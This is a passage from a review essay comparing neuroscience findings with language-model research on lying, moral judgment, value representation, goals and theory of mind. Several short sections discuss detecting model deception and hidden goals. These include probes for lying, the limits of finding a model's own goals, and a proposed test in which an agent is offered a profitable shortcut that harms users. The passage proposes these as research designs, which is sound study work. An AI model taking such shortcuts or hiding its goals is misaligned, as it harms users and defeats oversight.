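Researchers would have to decide what the model does in the game. If it reads the volunteers' choices, its activations relate to someone else's lies, while the scans come from people telling their own. If it makes its own choices, it will lie in different rounds from the volunteers, and researchers could compare only average patterns or rounds in which both made the same choice. In either case, the AUC for single rounds is 56%, so even a model that represented lying exactly as people do would match these scans only weakly.

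## Values and moral judgment

People use the word "value" for three things: what an option is worth to someone, a judgment that an act is right or wrong, and a principle someone holds. For example, a person who finds a wallet containing $200 may want the money, think it would be wrong to keep it, and believe in general that people should return what isn't theirs. She can also act on one of these and not the others. She might keep the wallet even though she thinks this is wrong, or return it only because a camera was watching.

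| | What it concerns | Typical measure in people | Typical measure in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | One option, for one person | Choices, such as money now or more money later | Ratings of how much something is worth |
| Moral judgment | One act | Ratings of how wrong the act is | Whether the model completes a description of the act with "justified" or "wrong" |
| Principle | Many acts and situations | Questionnaires about moral beliefs | Answers to the same questionnaires |

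Neuroscientists have studied worth and moral judgment for years but have much less brain evidence about principles. Very few studies compare brain data on any of these three topics with a language model.

### A common scale of worth

One influential hypothesis is that the brain compares different options, such as a meal and a concert, on a common scale of worth, or "common currency". The main evidence comes from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, where activity rises with how much a person values a sum of money. Researchers have proposed that the same scale covers food, art, praise and moral choices. For example, Shenhav and Greene (2010) reported that activity in this region tracks the expected number of deaths in a moral dilemma.

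That number is the same for everyone, so it can't measure how much a particular person values the lives at stake. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* (Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared choices about money and lives in the same people. In the financial task, volunteers chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. In the moral task, they decided whether to end the life support of a patient in a coma, whose organs could save up to ten others. The patient's criminal record ranged from none to serial murder.

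The researchers fitted the same standard formula to both sets of choices:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

For money, $A$ is the amount, $D$ is the delay in days, and $k$ measures how quickly delay reduces the value for a given person. Someone with a $k$ of 0.02 would value 60 francs in 30 days at 60/1.6, or 37.50 francs today. For lives, $A$ is the number of people saved and $D$ is how much the patient deserved to live, based on the criminal record.

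Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with the value of the money, as expected, while activity elsewhere, including the right temporoparietal junction, varied with the value of the lives. People who discounted delayed money steeply were no more likely to discount lives steeply (correlation −0.05). Ugazio and colleagues conclude that the brain values lives and money on separate scales.

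However, the financial task concerned the volunteers' own money, while the moral task concerned strangers and their pasts. The temporoparietal junction is also active when people think about others, so its activity may reflect such thinking instead of a moral scale. A task about money for somebody else would have helped separate these two explanations.

*Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* avoids some of this difficulty because its volunteers made moral and perceptual choices about identical stimuli. The same mathematical model of decision-making fitted both kinds of choice, but they produced different patterns of brain activity. In Marr's terms, their algorithms were similar but their implementations differed. As the conflict between options increased, activity in the temporoparietal junction rose for one kind of choice and fell for the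 other. Neither study rules out a common scale for material goods, but together they make it doubtful that the scale also covers moral choices.

### How the brain responds to wrongdoing

People usually judge deliberate harm more harshly than an accident with the same result. Koster-Hale and colleagues (2013) scanned volunteers as they read short stories about both. The researchers could tell deliberate from accidental harm by the pattern of activity across voxels in the right temporoparietal junction.

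Most evidence linking the right temporo-parietal junction to moral judgment is correlational. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* provides some causal evidence, since a weak current applied over the area changed how people used mitigating circumstances in their judgments. A representation of intention is only one input to a moral judgment. Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017), in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, found that a network associated with empathy for pain encoded how much harm an act caused. The severity of people's judgments varied with this network's activity.

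Other studies compare different kinds of wrongdoing. Moral foundations theory divides moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people to test whether the brain distinguishes these groups. All the foundations engaged regions also used to reason about other minds, but a classifier could identify from the scans which foundation a person was judging. Hopp said in a UC Santa Barbara news article about the study, *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns*, that the findings suggest unified and pluralist accounts of morality can both be partly right.

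Brain responses to the moral foundations also differed between liberals and conservatives. This is the closest these studies come to evidence about principles, but it is indirect, because political orientation only roughly summarizes what someone believes, and a difference in brain activity doesn't show which principle produced it.

A classifier that identifies a story's moral foundation might be relying on its subject matter. Stories about sanctity tend to involve bodies and food, for example, while stories about authority involve parents and bosses. *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger* (Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar confound in research on disgust. In its experiment with 22 people, moral violations and things like faeces activated overlapping brain regions, but the overlap came from physically disgusting details in the moral stories, not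 from the violations. The overlap could otherwise suggest that moral disgust grew out of physical disgust.

Researchers' categories can also shape their results. Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017) used RSA to compare violations of harm and purity. They acknowledge that they sorted their stories into these groups beforehand, so they could not directly assess how the brain would organise unsorted stories. Chen (2025) studied moral inference during natural viewing instead of explicit verdicts on dilemmas, and found four main dimensions with partly shared and partly separate neural bases.

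The most useful brain measure for comparison with AI models so far may be a pattern of activity that predicts how wrong a person will judge an act to be. Hopp, Youk and colleagues developed one in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations*, using data from 151 people across several datasets. It also predicted the judgments of new people. The pattern partly overlapped with those for negative emotion and disgust, so a model could resemble it without representing wrongness itself.

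### The first comparison with language models

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) describe their study as the first to measure the similarity between brains and models in moral reasoning. They also tested whether training a model on brain data would increase that similarity. Cirstea, who argued for using such similarity as evidence about AI models, supervised the study.

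The researchers used the recordings from Koster-Hale and colleagues, whose volunteers had rated each act on a four-point scale, and summarised each scan as 1,024 numbers, one for each region in a brain atlas. For the moral task, they used the common-sense part of ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday scenarios that people have labelled acceptable or wrong.

The four models were BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, with 108 million to 864 million parameters. These older models are designed mainly to classify texts, not to hold a conversation. Karpov and colleagues added output layers that predicted the moral label, the activity in the 1,024 regions, or both. They then fine-tuned the models in 450 runs, using ETHICS, the scans, or both, either together or in sequence.

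The brain scores, averaged over all of a model's layers, hardly changed:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ETHICS | After ETHICS and fMRI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | Not reported | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.266 | 0.273 |

The standard deviations were around 0.1, far larger than any of these differences. Training DeBERTa on the scans and then on ETHICS lowered its score to 0.237.

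Brain data did not reliably improve moral classification either. RoBERTa averaged 79.0% on the standard test after training on ETHICS alone and 80.6% with the scans added. DeBERTa's average fell from 64.1% over only three runs to 52.9% over nine, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best ETHICS-only DeBERTa run reached 92.3%, so some of the others had evidently failed to learn the task.

The researchers also calculated scores for brain regions associated with moral reasoning, with thinking about other minds, with language and with vision. They included vision as a control because moral training shouldn't make a model better at predicting visual activity. The models scored no better in the other regions than in the visual ones.

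### What the null result can show

This last comparison is the most informative part of the study. If visual regions score as well, a score of 0.27 is weak evidence that DeBERTa represents morality somewhat as people do. The volunteers read the stories, so activity in their visual cortex probably varied with the amount and timing of the text. Karpov and colleagues don't report how well text length or an untrained model predicts the scans.

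The study also shows that this way of fine-tuning these models on these recordings didn't work. That doesn't establish that language models represent right and wrong differently from people, because the models were small and old even in 2024, and a larger one may have representations they lack.

The atlas may also have removed the relevant signal. Koster-Hale and colleagues distinguished intended from accidental harm by patterns across individual voxels. Suppose two voxels in a region have activity of 3 and 1 for intended harm, and 1 and 3 for accidents. The patterns differ, but the average is 2 for both. Karpov and colleagues' regions are weighted combinations of many voxels, so they could lose a difference in pattern even if they preserve a difference in overall activity.

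The small amount of data is another limitation. Fitting 1,024 outputs to a few minutes of moral stories per person makes it easy for a large model to learn noise. Karpov and colleagues see the result as a reason to gather more recordings of moral reasoning. Without a noise ceiling, it is also unclear how much higher the scores could have been.

The experiment was therefore quite likely to fail whether or not brains and models represent morality similarly, so its failure should change the odds that they do very little. A success would have needed the same scrutiny, because fine-tuning could have raised the scores by teaching the models about the timing of the scans.

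### Later comparisons on moral material

Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025) make a stronger claim in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*. They used RSA to study several mid-sized language models. The moral foundations were easiest to decode from the models' middle layers. Activity in those layers was also most similar to activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the brain towards the back, and it predicted how wrong people judged acts to be.

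Karami and colleagues interpret this as a sign that brains and models share a "computational substrate" for moral evaluation, but RSA can't establish that. Stories about the same moral foundation tend to share a topic, and that alone could lead a brain and a model to group them in the same way. The region is also not specific to morality. It was one of the areas that tracked the value of lives in the study by Ugazio and colleagues, but earlier research had linked it to the value of money as well.

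*MoralNet* (Lauer, 2025) uses pictures instead of text. Lauer trained an image model on 2,941 images with human moral ratings, then compared its representations with activity in people's visual cortex. Lauer hypothesizes that visual features such as colours and objects are enough to evoke some moral intuitions. If that is right, visual regions would be a poor control in studies that use pictures. The results are preliminary and concern quick reactions to images, not reasoning about what someone intended.

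### Moral, grammatical and economic good

Several 2026 studies that used no brain data examined how models represent values. Their findings matter for brain comparisons because they suggest that a direction that appears to represent moral value might represent something much more general.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models confuse moral value with other kinds of value. They wrote 17 sentences describing acts from very bad to very good, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. For example, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" became "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". The correlation between ratings of morality and grammar was only 0.05 for people, but 0.46 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B.

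The moral content of a sentence affected how the Qwen model rated its grammar. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water at 9.29. Grammatical errors didn't affect the moral ratings. Large closed models did not show this effect of moral content on grammar ratings.

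Immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both fairly rare, so the Qwen model might have been responding to their unfamiliarity. Cho and colleagues tested this with sentences matched for the probability the model assigned them, and the correlation was still 0.40.

Cho and colleagues also tested economic value by adding an irrelevant object to each scene, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. Ratings of economic value depended on the scene's morality in many models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4 nano. This test is less convincing because they compared the ratings with shop prices, not with people's answers to the same question. A person asked about the economic value of a sentence on kidney donation might not think of the watch either. The scale also went up to $1,000,000, which left little room to distinguish the watches.

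The models' activations showed a similar overlap. Cho and colleagues calculated a direction for each kind of value by subtracting means, then measured where each sentence fell along it. In one layer of the Qwen model, positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. The researchers then reversed the activations along the moral direction $d$, which has length 1:

$$h' = h - 2\left(h^{\top}d\right)d$$

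Subtracting the component once would remove it, but that had not worked reliably in validation tests. Subtracting it twice reverses its sign, so a value of 3 becomes −3. After this reversal, the Qwen model's grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the grammar and economic ratings.

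Cho and colleagues suspect that models learn the overlap from the many uses of words like "good". Versions of the models without instruction tuning also had the overlap, so instruction tuning can't be the only cause. The human ratings show that people can report on morality and grammar separately, but not whether the brain uses a shared signal before producing those reports.

### Foundations that models can distinguish

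In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the five moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They calculated a direction for each foundation from about 200 short scenarios, and used breaches of social convention as a control. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

All five directions distinguished the relevant posts to some extent, even in models without instruction tuning. Yu and colleagues call the foundations highly separable and see this as support for the theory that morality has several distinct parts. The smallest differences were weak, though. AUCs only had to exceed 0.55, and the researchers had chosen the layer with the largest separation. Subtracting one mean from another produces a direction for any category a researcher chooses, so finding five directions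 doesn't show that a model divides morality into five parts.

The intervention results are stronger. Adding a moral foundation's direction to a model's activations steadily shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. It also changed answers about political ideology and other values. Yu and colleagues consider these changes consistent with psychological theory, but the changes also suggest that the directions are not limited to one foundation.

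Li, Teng and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models*, draw a much less favourable conclusion from 23 models. They argue that language models compress distinct moral concepts into uniform probability distributions, and that training a model's behaviour may not fix this. The two studies may disagree less than it seems, since a classifier can detect a distinction even if it is small compared with everything else in the activations.

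### A circuit for judging almost anything

A model might recognise that theft is a moral matter but judge it with the same components it uses for bad manners. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, and five annotators confirmed which standard each pair involved. This left 227 pairs, such as these, in shortened form:

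| Standard | Situation | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | A child is crying at a playground | Comforting the child | Mocking the child |
| Etiquette | A guest arrives at a party | Greeting the host | Avoiding the host |
| Prudence | Someone is about to go camping for the first time | Inspecting the tent | Forgetting the tent |

Each model had to continue a phrase that ended in "is morally" or "is". The researchers measured how much more likely the model was to choose words such as "good" than words such as "wrong".

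They focused on attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head, they copied its output from the better version of a pair into the worse one and recorded how far the verdict changed. If $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$, its share of the total is

$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

The researchers had used a separate set of pairs to select the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral prompts. If those heads were specific to morality, they should account for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence. But the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. Both kinds of judgment also depended on these heads. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing them eliminated 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable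 acts, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

Shares matter because the raw effects gave a very different impression. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral prompts than neutral ones, so most of the model's heads could have been mistaken for a moral circuit. A brain study has the same problem if it calls a region moral because it is more active for moral stories than neutral ones.

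The heads also mattered for judgments that were not about conduct. When the word "morally" was left out, they were as important for comparing winning a raffle with losing one as for comparing good and bad manners. They were somewhat less important when the phrase was about a thing, such as the taste of strawberries. Liga and colleagues also found a direction that made verdicts on moral acts, other conduct and things more favourable in all 14 models.

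Even so, the models could identify which standard applied. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they gave the annotators' answer for 81% to 92% of prompts. In eight of the models, the researchers then removed or exchanged the direction that carries this information. In seven, this weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts less or not at all. This helps reconcile the result with that of Yu and colleagues. The models contain information about the kind of moral concern, but most of the verdict comes from components that also evaluate many other things.

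### A shared scale or a shared confound

The brain's proposed common scale of worth seems like a natural counterpart to a model's general direction for evaluation. But even if activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex matched positions along that direction, the match might not mean that people and models value things in the same way.

The match could easily come from a confound. Good outcomes are usually both pleasant to read about and morally acceptable, while bad ones are often neither. Suppose a brain region tracks only how much an option is worth to the person choosing, and a model's direction tracks only whether the option is right. Here 1 means a high score and −1 a low one:

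| Option | Brain region: worth | Model direction: moral verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a $500 bonus she has earned | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble away $500 she owes a friend | −1 | −1 |
| Keep a lost wallet with $500 in it | 1 | −1 |
| Pay $500 for a window she broke when nobody was looking | −1 | 1 |

If an experiment used only the bonus and the gambling, the two systems would match perfectly. The wallet and the window are useful because they put worth and morality in conflict, which brings the correlation between the systems across all four options to zero.

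Even this set doesn't separate a common scale of worth from a response to pleasant and unpleasant words. To do that, researchers would need options with the same emotional tone but different worth. Emotional tone is a serious concern because the brain pattern for wrongness overlaps with the one for negative emotion, and the model's direction also changes verdicts on strawberries.

A match would mean more if the brain and the model both used the scale to make trade-offs. Researchers proposed a common currency because it could explain how people choose between unlike things. To test whether a model uses its direction this way, researchers could offer it choices between money and fairness, then shift its activations for one option along the direction. If the direction is a scale of worth, the shift should change which option the model chooses and how much money it would give up.

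Close similarity might also be the wrong target for moral choices. If Ugazio and colleagues are right, people don't use the same scale for decisions about lives as for decisions about money, so a model that put both on one scale would be less like a person. On current evidence, a match between the brain's scale of worth and a model's evaluation direction would probably reflect a general difference between good and bad things, not shared values.

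### Knowing what people value

A successful comparison would not show whether a model acts on the values it represents. A con artist may understand what his victims care about and use it against them. When he reads stories in a scanner, his brain activity could differ between right and wrong acts as clearly as anyone's. Similarly, a model trained on the ETHICS dataset learns to predict which acts people consider wrong, but it may not avoid those acts itself.

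Most of the evidence from both brains and models concerns judgment. Volunteers in these brain studies rate what strangers did or make decisions about imaginary patients, while the models label acts or fill in questionnaires. Interventions such as those of Yu and colleagues go further than probes by showing that a direction affects the model's answers, but they don't show that it affects whether the model acts on a value such as loyalty.

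Liga and colleagues also ran a test closer to behaviour, in which they presented the two versions of each pair as options and had the model complete the sentence "I choose Option". Removing the ten heads reduced the preference for the better version by a median of 24% on moral pairs, compared with 5% for random heads. But removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only six of the 14 models. The components behind a model's verdicts may therefore differ from those behind its choices, although these choices had no consequences either.

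A better test would give an AI agent a task with a profitable shortcut that harms the user, without asking for its moral opinion during the task. Researchers could weaken the agent's representation of the harm as wrong and see whether it takes the shortcut more often. If it doesn't, but it stops calling the shortcut wrong when asked separately, the representation affects what the agent says about morality but not what it does.

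## Goals, intentions and other people's beliefs

A goal is a represented outcome that guides choice. A driver whose goal is to reach a hospital represents getting there in some way, and this representation affects which turns she takes. Both parts of the definition matter, because people and models represent many outcomes that they aren't trying to bring about:

| Case | Example | What happens if the road closes |
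|---|---|---|
| Goal | A driver wants to reach the hospital | She looks for another route |
| Prediction | A passenger expects his bus to pass the hospital | He stops expecting it |
| Instruction held in memory | A clerk remembers a note telling drivers to go to the hospital | He still remembers the note |
| Description of someone else's goal | A reader knows that a character is trying to reach the hospital | She expects the character to look for another route |

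An instruction becomes a goal only if the person adopts it. The difference between a goal and a prediction is easiest to see in a simple formula for planning:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid s, a)\,G(o)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ an action and $o$ an outcome. $P$ is the predicted chance that the action leads to the outcome, and $G$ is how strongly the person favours that outcome. The best action, $a^{*}$, is the one with the highest total. If the driver cares only about arriving in time, and thinks the motorway gives her a 90% chance and the back road 60%, she takes the motorway. If news of an accident lowers the motorway's chance to 30%, she switches to the back road, but her goal stays the same. If she hears that the patient has gone home, $G$ changes, and she drives somewhere else.

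Language models constantly represent goals that they may not have. To continue a story about a burglar who wants to open a safe, a model has to keep track of his goal so that, if his drill breaks, the model can write that he tries something else. A probe could detect the burglar's goal perfectly without revealing any goals of the model's own.

Intervening on the activations may not settle the matter either. If researchers replaced the safe with a jewellery box in the model's activations, the burglar in the story would probably go after the jewellery box. That would show that the representation guides what the model writes, but researchers would also have to show that it guides what the model does outside the story, for example when it works as an agent with access to real files. If the agent's first attempt fails and it finds another way to the same outcome, that outcome is more likely to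 be its goal.

### A hidden intention to add or subtract

Activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, increases when people pursue goals. But Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) point out in *Reading hidden intentions in the human brain* that this activity might reflect preparation for a movement rather than the intention itself. They asked volunteers to secretly choose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and to keep the choice in mind until the numbers appeared on a screen.

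The Max Planck Society's *Revealing secret intentions in the brain* reports that researchers could tell which of two operations a volunteer had chosen with 70% accuracy, using fMRI activity from before the numbers appeared. Guessing would give 50%. The volunteers chose for themselves and couldn't have started the calculation yet, so the classifier must have detected something about the choice, rather than the calculation or an instruction from the experimenter.

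The volunteers may still have been giving themselves an instruction, for example by silently repeating the word "add". Researchers could check this by asking volunteers to memorise the word "add" for a later test while they prepare to subtract. If the classifier then predicted "add", it would be detecting the contents of memory rather than the intention.

Haynes told Live Science, in *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, that the brain stores plans it is carrying out slightly further back than intentions for later. A detector trained on people preparing to act might therefore miss the same goal once they start acting on it. Haynes also said the research could not lead to a general mind-reading device, because researchers must first observe people thinking various kinds of thoughts. Probes trained on labelled examples have the same limitation, because nobody can supply examples of a model's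 own goals without already knowing what they are.

### What a game-playing network shares with a player

A deep Q-network is a neural network that learns to play a video game by trial and error. For each possible action, it estimates how many points will follow. This single number combines the prediction and the goal from the planning formula, so the network has no explicit representation of an outcome that researchers could swap for another.

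*Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (Cross, Cockburn and colleagues, 2021) compared deep reinforcement learning networks with six people who each spent 4.5 hours playing three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders) during fMRI. The researchers trained a network on each game without human data, then gave it the screens the volunteers had seen. They reduced the activations in each hidden layer to 100 dimensions and used these in an encoding model to predict the volunteers' brain activity.

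The activations predicted activity in the upper visual pathway, movement areas and the posterior parietal cortex, which helps people act on what they see. A classifier could also use the activations to identify whether a volunteer was moving left or right, with 84% accuracy in Enduro, 75% in Pong and 68% in Space Invaders.

Cross and colleagues tested simpler explanations by comparing the network with the players' movements, a compressed version of the pixels, a network trained on one of the other games, and a network trained only to compress and reconstruct the screen. The original network predicted brain activity better than all four in every participant except one. The last comparison is the most useful because the compression network learns about the screen but not about points or actions, so some of the similarity probably comes from learning what matters for play.

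For Pong, RSA compared the positions of the ball and paddles and the ball's velocity with activity in the network and the brain. Distances based on these features had a correlation of 0.55 with distances in the network's last hidden layer, but only 0.06 with distances between the raw pixels. The features also matched the arrangement of brain activity in all the areas tested.

This is good evidence that the brain and the network both represent the situation in a form useful for acting. It isn't evidence of a shared goal, since a player trying to lose at Pong would also have to track the ball. Everyone in the study was trying to score, so nothing in the recordings varied with the goal. Researchers could fix this by asking volunteers to lose on purpose in some rounds. The positions of the ball and paddles would matter just as much, but the player would want the opposite outcome.

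### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Tomov and colleagues (2023) scanned 32 people as they learned to play simple video games with unfamiliar rules. Each person played six games, with nine one-minute levels per game. The objects were unlabelled coloured squares, so players had to work out what each one did and how to win.

Tomov and colleagues compared a deep Q-network with a program called the Explore-Model-Plan Agent (EMPA). EMPA starts with a large set of possible rules, such as "touching a blue square ends the game", and updates the probability of each as it plays. It plans by simulating the results of different sequences of actions under its current theory of the game. EMPA therefore keeps its predictions separate from its goals, which makes it a better candidate than a Q-network for studying goals.

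Two studies from May 2026 used the same recordings to test language models. In *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) gave the players' screens to four models that process images as well as text. Two were general-purpose, and two had further training on operating computer programs. The average correlation between predicted and recorded activity across the whole cortex was 0.029 for the general-purpose models, 0.013 for EMPA and 0.005 for the Q-network.

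The ranking was statistically reliable, but the models weren't compared on equal terms. The researchers represented EMPA with eight measures, such as its surprise and whether it had just changed its theory, but they represented the Q-network only by how often it took each action. Cross and colleagues had used the activations of the network's hidden layers, which contain much more information. The language models kept their advantage when reduced to eight dimensions, but the other two models still lacked the information the researchers had left out. All the correlations are also tiny. A correlation of 0.029 corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variance, although the average includes many parts of the cortex that may have little to do with the game.

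One of EMPA's eight measures was the reward it expected from pursuing its current goals. The combined score doesn't show whether this measure contributed anything. A separate score for it would be more relevant to goals than the ranking of whole models.

In *Reason to Play* (2026), Botos, Kumar and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The largest model had hundreds of billions of parameters. The models received each screen as text, with colours and positions but no names that would reveal what an object did.

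The models discovered how to win about as quickly as people did, while deep reinforcement-learning networks needed orders of magnitude more steps. However, people solved 75% of levels, compared with 11% to 65% for the models. The models were also less efficient than people after their first win. On a second attempt at the same level, the smaller models often repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. Inferring a model's goal from what it writes can therefore be misleading.

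The models' activations predicted brain activity about ten times better than the reinforcement-learning networks did, and more than six times better than models of the same design with random weights. But the model that best predicted brain activity was not the one that played most like a person. Botos and colleagues also changed the models' inputs and concluded that the similarity to brain activity came from how the models represented the game state, not from their planning or reasoning.

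Oota and colleagues found a similar result. They used an action prompt, which asked a model to choose an action and then justify it, and a reasoning prompt, which asked for an analysis before the recommendation. For the general-purpose models, the two prompts contributed similar amounts of unique variance, 12.4% for action and 9.5% for reasoning. For the models trained to operate programs, action contributed 25.6% and reasoning −8.2%, which means that adding activations from the reasoning prompt made predictions on new data worse. In a separate test with Qwen3.5, activations from the model's written reasoning also tended to predict brain activity less well than activations from its chosen action.

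Neither study is strong evidence that models plan differently from people, because both used the same 32 players and written reasoning may be a poor guide to how a model plans internally. Still, the best current comparisons on an interactive task found similarity in how models and people represent the situation, but little sign of similarity in how they plan.

The recordings could support a better test of goals, because players didn't know at the start what counted as winning. Researchers could compare brain activity just before and just after a player discovers the winning condition, while the screen looks much the same. They could also check whether a model's activations change similarly when it makes the same discovery. Surprise would be a confound, so the comparison should include discoveries that don't affect how to win.

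### Centaur and the two-step task

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on human choices instead of game scores. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on descriptions of 160 psychology experiments and the choices more than 60,000 people made in them. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts what a participant will choose next.

The researchers measured how well Centaur predicts people's choices with the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the choice a person made. For people outside the training data, the average was 0.44 for Centaur (equivalent to a typical probability of 64% for each choice), 0.58 for the original Llama (56%) and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments (57%).

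The team then tested whether learning to predict choices had also made the activations more similar to brain activity. They used fMRI recordings of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the two-step task. In one version of this task, the player chooses between two spaceships. Each spaceship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other one, and the player looks for treasure after landing.

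Suppose the first ship usually flies to the red planet, but this time it takes the player to the blue planet, where she finds treasure. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded would choose the first ship again, while one who plans would take the second ship, which usually goes to the blue planet. Most people do some of each. The task is more informative about planning than an ordinary gambling game because the player who plans is using a prediction to reach an outcome she wants.

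The people in the scanner played versions of the task with flying carpets or abstract symbols, neither of which was in Centaur's training data. Binz and colleagues recorded the model's activations before each choice and after each result, and used them to predict the average activity in each brain region. Centaur's activations predicted this activity better than the original Llama's at every layer tested. Both models' activations also predicted it much better than a traditional psychological model of the task did.

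Llama is a good control for Centaur because the two models have almost the same design and are given the same text. The improvement must therefore come from fine-tuning on choices, which could help in several ways. Centaur may have become better at representing the player's plan, or only at predicting which button she is about to press or how she will react to a reward. Any of these changes would make activity easier to predict in a region that prepares finger movements. Guest and Martin's objection applies here too, since a model that predicts behaviour and brain activity well may still produce its predictions in a different way from the brain.

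Centaur is also an awkward model for studying an AI system's goals. It is trained to predict what a participant will do, whatever the participant wants. Under the definition, even a perfect representation of the player's desire for treasure would describe someone else's goal.

### Neurons that track another person's belief

To work out someone's goals or deceive him, a person often has to know what he believes. In a standard false-belief test, a volunteer hears a short story in which she and Tom both see a jar on a table, and she moves it to a cupboard after he leaves. She then has to say where Tom thinks the jar is. To answer correctly that he thinks it is on the table, she has to set aside her own knowledge that it was moved.

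Brain scans have linked tasks that involve reasoning about other people's goals, intentions and beliefs to several areas, including the temporoparietal junction, where activity also differs between intended and accidental harm. The meta-analysis *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing* found consistent activity in this area and in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the midline of the frontal lobes.

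*Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from individual neurons in this second area. The main experiment included 11 patients who were awake during surgery to implant electrodes for conditions such as tremor and Parkinson's disease. Of 212 neurons, 49 (23%) responded differently to questions about true and false beliefs. At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone would produce about five.

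The controls are the best part of the study. A neuron that seems to track Tom's false belief might only be responding to the jar having moved. The researchers therefore tested the same neurons on stories in which Tom watches the move through a window, so that his belief is true, and on stories about an outdated photograph. They also recorded 112 more neurons in four other patients, who judged whether their own imagined beliefs were true or false. Thirty of those neurons distinguished other people's true beliefs from false ones, and the last row of the table shows how well these 30 did the same for the patients' own beliefs.

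| What the neurons had to distinguish | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Tom's false belief from his true belief | 78% |
| Tom's false belief from cases where he watched the move | 77% |
| An outdated photograph from an accurate one | 50% |
| The patient's own imagined false beliefs from true ones | 49% |

The neurons therefore seem to track what another person believes, not just whether something has changed. Their activity also distinguished true from false beliefs more accurately when the patient answered correctly (72%) than when she didn't (56%).

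A liar has to represent both what he believes and what his listener believes, and these recordings suggest that the brain uses largely different neurons for the two. A deception detector trained on stories about other people's mistaken beliefs might therefore fail to find the speaker's own beliefs. The evidence about the patients' own beliefs is weaker than the rest, though, because people can't knowingly hold a false belief, so the patients could only imagine having one.

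### The same questions in language models

In *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (2023), Jamali, Williams and Cai looked for similar responses in language models from four families, with up to 40 billion parameters. They gave the models 76 stories in pairs, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. They used the same questions as the human study and edited its stories slightly so that the two in each pair were similar in length. They averaged each of a model's activations over the words of the question and tested whether this average differed between true and false beliefs.

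In Falcon-40B, 6.3% of the activations in the most responsive layer differed. The average was 3.9% for the larger models and 0.6% for the smaller ones. Scrambling the words of the stories lowered the percentage in the larger models. A classifier using all the activations in a layer identified new stories with an average accuracy of 75% in the larger models. When the words were scrambled, accuracy across all models was 55%.

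Jamali, Williams and Cai call the resemblance to the brain "striking", but they only set the models' 6.3% beside the 23% of neurons. They did not check whether the stories that produced a strong response in the neurons also did so in the models. The percentages are also hard to compare, because they come from different statistical tests, and because the model figure is from the best of many layers while the brain figure is from one area that surgeons could reach.

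The model study also lacked the controls that made the human one convincing. In one pair of stories, Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter. In the false-belief version it falls on the floor, and in the true-belief version nobody touches it. An activation that tracked only whether the wallet had moved would distinguish these versions without representing anything about Charles. It would be easy to rule this out by also giving the model the story in which Tom watches through the window.

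The models also did poorly on the task, answering 52% of questions about false beliefs correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best model reached 69%. Current models are far more capable, so the experiment is worth repeating. Researchers could apply RSA to the original recordings to test whether stories that produce similar activity in the neurons also do so in the models, although few patients had more than about a dozen neurons recorded at once.

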